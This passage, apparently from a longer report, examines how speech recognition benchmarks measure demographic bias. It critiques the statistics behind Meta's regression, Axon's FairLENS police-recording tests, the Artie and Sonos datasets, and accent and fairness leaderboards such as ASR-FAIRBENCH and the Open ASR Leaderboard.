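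One possible reason is that the regression describes a typical speaker, whereas the raw rate pools everyone's errors. In an invented example, ten white speakers say equally many words. Nine have an error rate of 2% and one has a rate of 22%, so the group's raw rate is 4%. Ten Black speakers each have a rate of 4.9%, which makes the white-to-Black ratio of raw rates 0.82. The regression works in logarithms, so the one extreme speaker counts for much less. It would put a typical white speaker at about 2.5%, roughly half the Black speakers' rate. For this to explain the real result, the white and Hispanic groups would need a few speakers the system transcribed very badly, and the Black group would need fewer.

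The other possibility is a mistake. Someone may have fitted the regression to the results of Meta's smaller model. That model's raw ratio was 0.54 between Hispanic and Black speakers and 0.57 between Middle Eastern or North African and Black speakers, close to the regression's 0.54 and 0.59. But the ratios for Native American speakers don't match, at 0.50 for the smaller model and 0.74 for the regression.

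At least one published ratio looks wrong. In the regression, people with medium incomes had 1.20 times the error rate of people with low incomes, and affluent people had 0.72 times the medium-income rate. Multiplying these gives affluent people 0.86 times the low-income rate, but the published figure is 1.14. That figure may be inverted, since 1 divided by 1.14 is 0.88, which is close to 0.86.

If the raw rates are a fair summary, Meta had nearly closed the racial gap on short commands by 2024, but if the regression is right, a typical Black speaker still had about twice as many errors as a typical white speaker. Error rates for each speaker would show which is right, but Veliche, Huang and colleagues published only group figures. Their regression also included only one label at a time plus the speaker effect, so its gender ratio of 1.39 still includes whatever part of the gender gap comes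 from race.

### FairLENS and police recordings

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created FairLENS with researchers at Texas A&M and Rice universities. Officers can use speech recognition to search body camera recordings, prepare transcripts for court and dictate reports. An error in any of these could affect a criminal case.

About 2,300 native English speakers recorded more than 300 hours for FairLENS. Most spoke alone, usually into a phone. Almost 500 speakers recorded dialogues on body cameras, about half indoors and half outdoors with background noise. The scripts include the Miranda warning, a pizza driver telling an officer that someone punched him, and a report on a noise complaint in which the speaker reads out the punctuation. In other recordings, people described a car accident in their own words. The scripts leave little room for dialect grammar, so FairLENS mostly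 tests pronunciation.

Wang and colleagues measure fairness by how far each group's error rate is from the system's overall rate:

d = | group's word error rate − overall word error rate |

They average d over the groups, so a lower score means a fairer system. For people speaking alone, the groups are all 71 pairings of two labels, such as Black women or Southern teenagers.

This score can hide a large racial gap. Suppose each race supplies a quarter of the speech, Black speakers have an error rate of 14% and everyone else has 6%, and no other label affects the error rate. The overall rate is 8%, so d is 6 points for Black speakers, 2 points for the other races and zero for pairings that leave race out. Only 10 of the 71 pairings involve Black speakers and 31 leave race out, so the average is 1.7 points despite the 8-point gap. A system with a 2% error rate for Black speakers and 10% for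 everyone else would get the same score, because d ignores the direction of the difference.

To decide whether one system is fairer than another, Wang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

1. For each group, subtract one system's d from the other's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring which system did better.
3. Add up the ranks of the groups where the first system had the larger d, and do the same for the second. If one total is much larger than the other, the difference in fairness is significant.

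The test needs many groups to work. With only four, such as the four races in FairLENS, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, so the test could not find one system significantly fairer than another at the usual 0.05 threshold. Using 71 pairings avoids this problem, but the test assumes independent comparisons and the pairings share people. For example, a Black woman from the South counts among Black women, Southern women and Black Southerners. The test will therefore tend to find significant differences too easily.

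Wang and colleagues tested 12 systems, including Whisper and products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A 2021 system from the transcription company Rev was the fairest for people speaking alone, though not by a significant margin. Truleo, which makes software for police, had the lowest error rate, but Amazon's and Microsoft's systems were about as accurate. Among the six systems that could transcribe dictation in real time, Microsoft's was clearly the most accurate and the fairest. Most of the versions tested date from 2021 or 2022, so a police department can't use this ranking to choose a system today.

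The results by group are probably more lasting. The systems did worse for Black and Asian speakers, teenagers and people with Southern accents, and these groups were largely the same across the systems Wang and colleagues used. Sex made the least difference of the four labels. Outdoor noise raised error rates more for some pairs of speakers, including pairs of Southerners and pairs of Hispanic speakers, than for others. Recordings made in a quiet room may therefore understate the gap between groups outdoors.

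### Artie and Sonos

Artie was a mobile game developer, according to Biometric Update's *Mobile game company Artie releases demographic bias detection for voice technologies*. Its corpus has no race labels. Men made 84% of the 1,712 recordings, and about a third of the recordings have no accent label. Meyer and colleagues listened again to recordings that Common Voice's volunteers had already approved and rejected 167 of 1,903 because the speech didn't match the transcript well enough.

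Character error rate counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. For Mozilla's DeepSpeech, it was 40.5% for Indian accents and 21.5% for American ones. It was 30.1% for women and 27.4% for men, a difference just short of statistical significance. Further training on all of Common Voice's English training recordings reduced the accent gap from 19.0 to 14.5 points. It also widened the gender gap from 2.7 to 3.6 points, which a test of accent alone would have missed. The gender gap became statistically significant even though the error rate fell for both women and men.

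The Sonos set has far more recordings, but it originally had no race labels. Sekkat and colleagues later recruited 50 white and 48 Black speakers to fill this gap. Instead of scoring individual words, they counted a command as correct only if the system identified the action and every detail, such as the artist and song. This is a sensible test for a smart speaker, because a user who gets the wrong song isn't helped by the system getting most of the words right.

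The odds that the system got a command right were 1.59 times as high for white speakers as for Black speakers. If it got 85% of Black speakers' commands right, for example, it would get about 90% of white speakers' commands right. Men's odds were initially 1.05 times as high as women's, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for region and second-language background. Women outnumbered men among Asian second-language speakers, the group the system served worst.

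Sekkat and colleagues treated every recording as independent, although the more than 94,000 recordings in the test portion came from only 572 people. Simulations by Liu, Veliche and Peng showed that this makes false alarms more likely. The racial result is based on just 98 people, so it needs confirming with a model that includes speaker effects.

### Leaderboards and developers' reports

One public leaderboard does use race. Rai and colleagues built ASR-FAIRBENCH on a 10% sample of Fair-Speech, about five and a half hours of audio, and anyone can submit a model to it. They gave results for five models, all at least two years old when the leaderboard appeared in 2025. Whisper medium came first, with an error rate of 6% and a fairness score of 56.6 out of 100. The much smaller Whisper tiny had a better fairness score, 64.8, but an error rate of 24%.

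The fairness score is hard to interpret. For each label, the group with the lowest error rate gets 100 and the group with the highest gets zero. The label's score is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of the recordings. Women made about 54% of Fair-Speech's recordings, so a system that does better for women starts at 54 on gender, whether the gap is a tenth of a point or 20 points. The size of the gap affects the score only through a penalty for statistical significance, which multiplies the score by p/0.05. With a p-value of 0.01, the 54 becomes 11. Because p-values also depend on the number of recordings, the same system could look less fair on a larger sample.

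The better-known leaderboards don't publish error rates by race. Srivastav and colleagues rank systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard by average error rate across datasets. Artificial Analysis' *Amazon Transcribe* gives an index that combines three datasets, with half the weight on one.

The Open ASR Leaderboard has moved towards testing accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 private test sets from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI, with almost 30 hours of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian English. Users can now see separate averages for American and non-American accents, but the main ranking excludes the private sets unless a user switches them on.

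Hugging Face withholds the score for each set so that developers can't tune their models to one accent or supplier. But only two of the six non-American sets are Indian, so an error rate 12 points higher on Indian English would raise the non-American average by 4 points. Black and white Americans are combined in a single American average.

Developers' own reports also include few accent tests. Metzger and colleagues counted 23 English tests in the reports on three systems from 2025, by Nvidia, Google and Meta, and 4 of these used datasets designed to include different accents. Their count didn't cover results by race, which a developer could publish separately, for instance in a model's release notes.

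Hugging Face already has about 16 hours of private American recordings, close to the 19.8 hours in the 2020 audit. To report a racial gap, it would need the speakers' self-reported race and enough Black and white speakers to compare. Its published description gives the balance of men and women for nine of the 11 sets but doesn't mention race.
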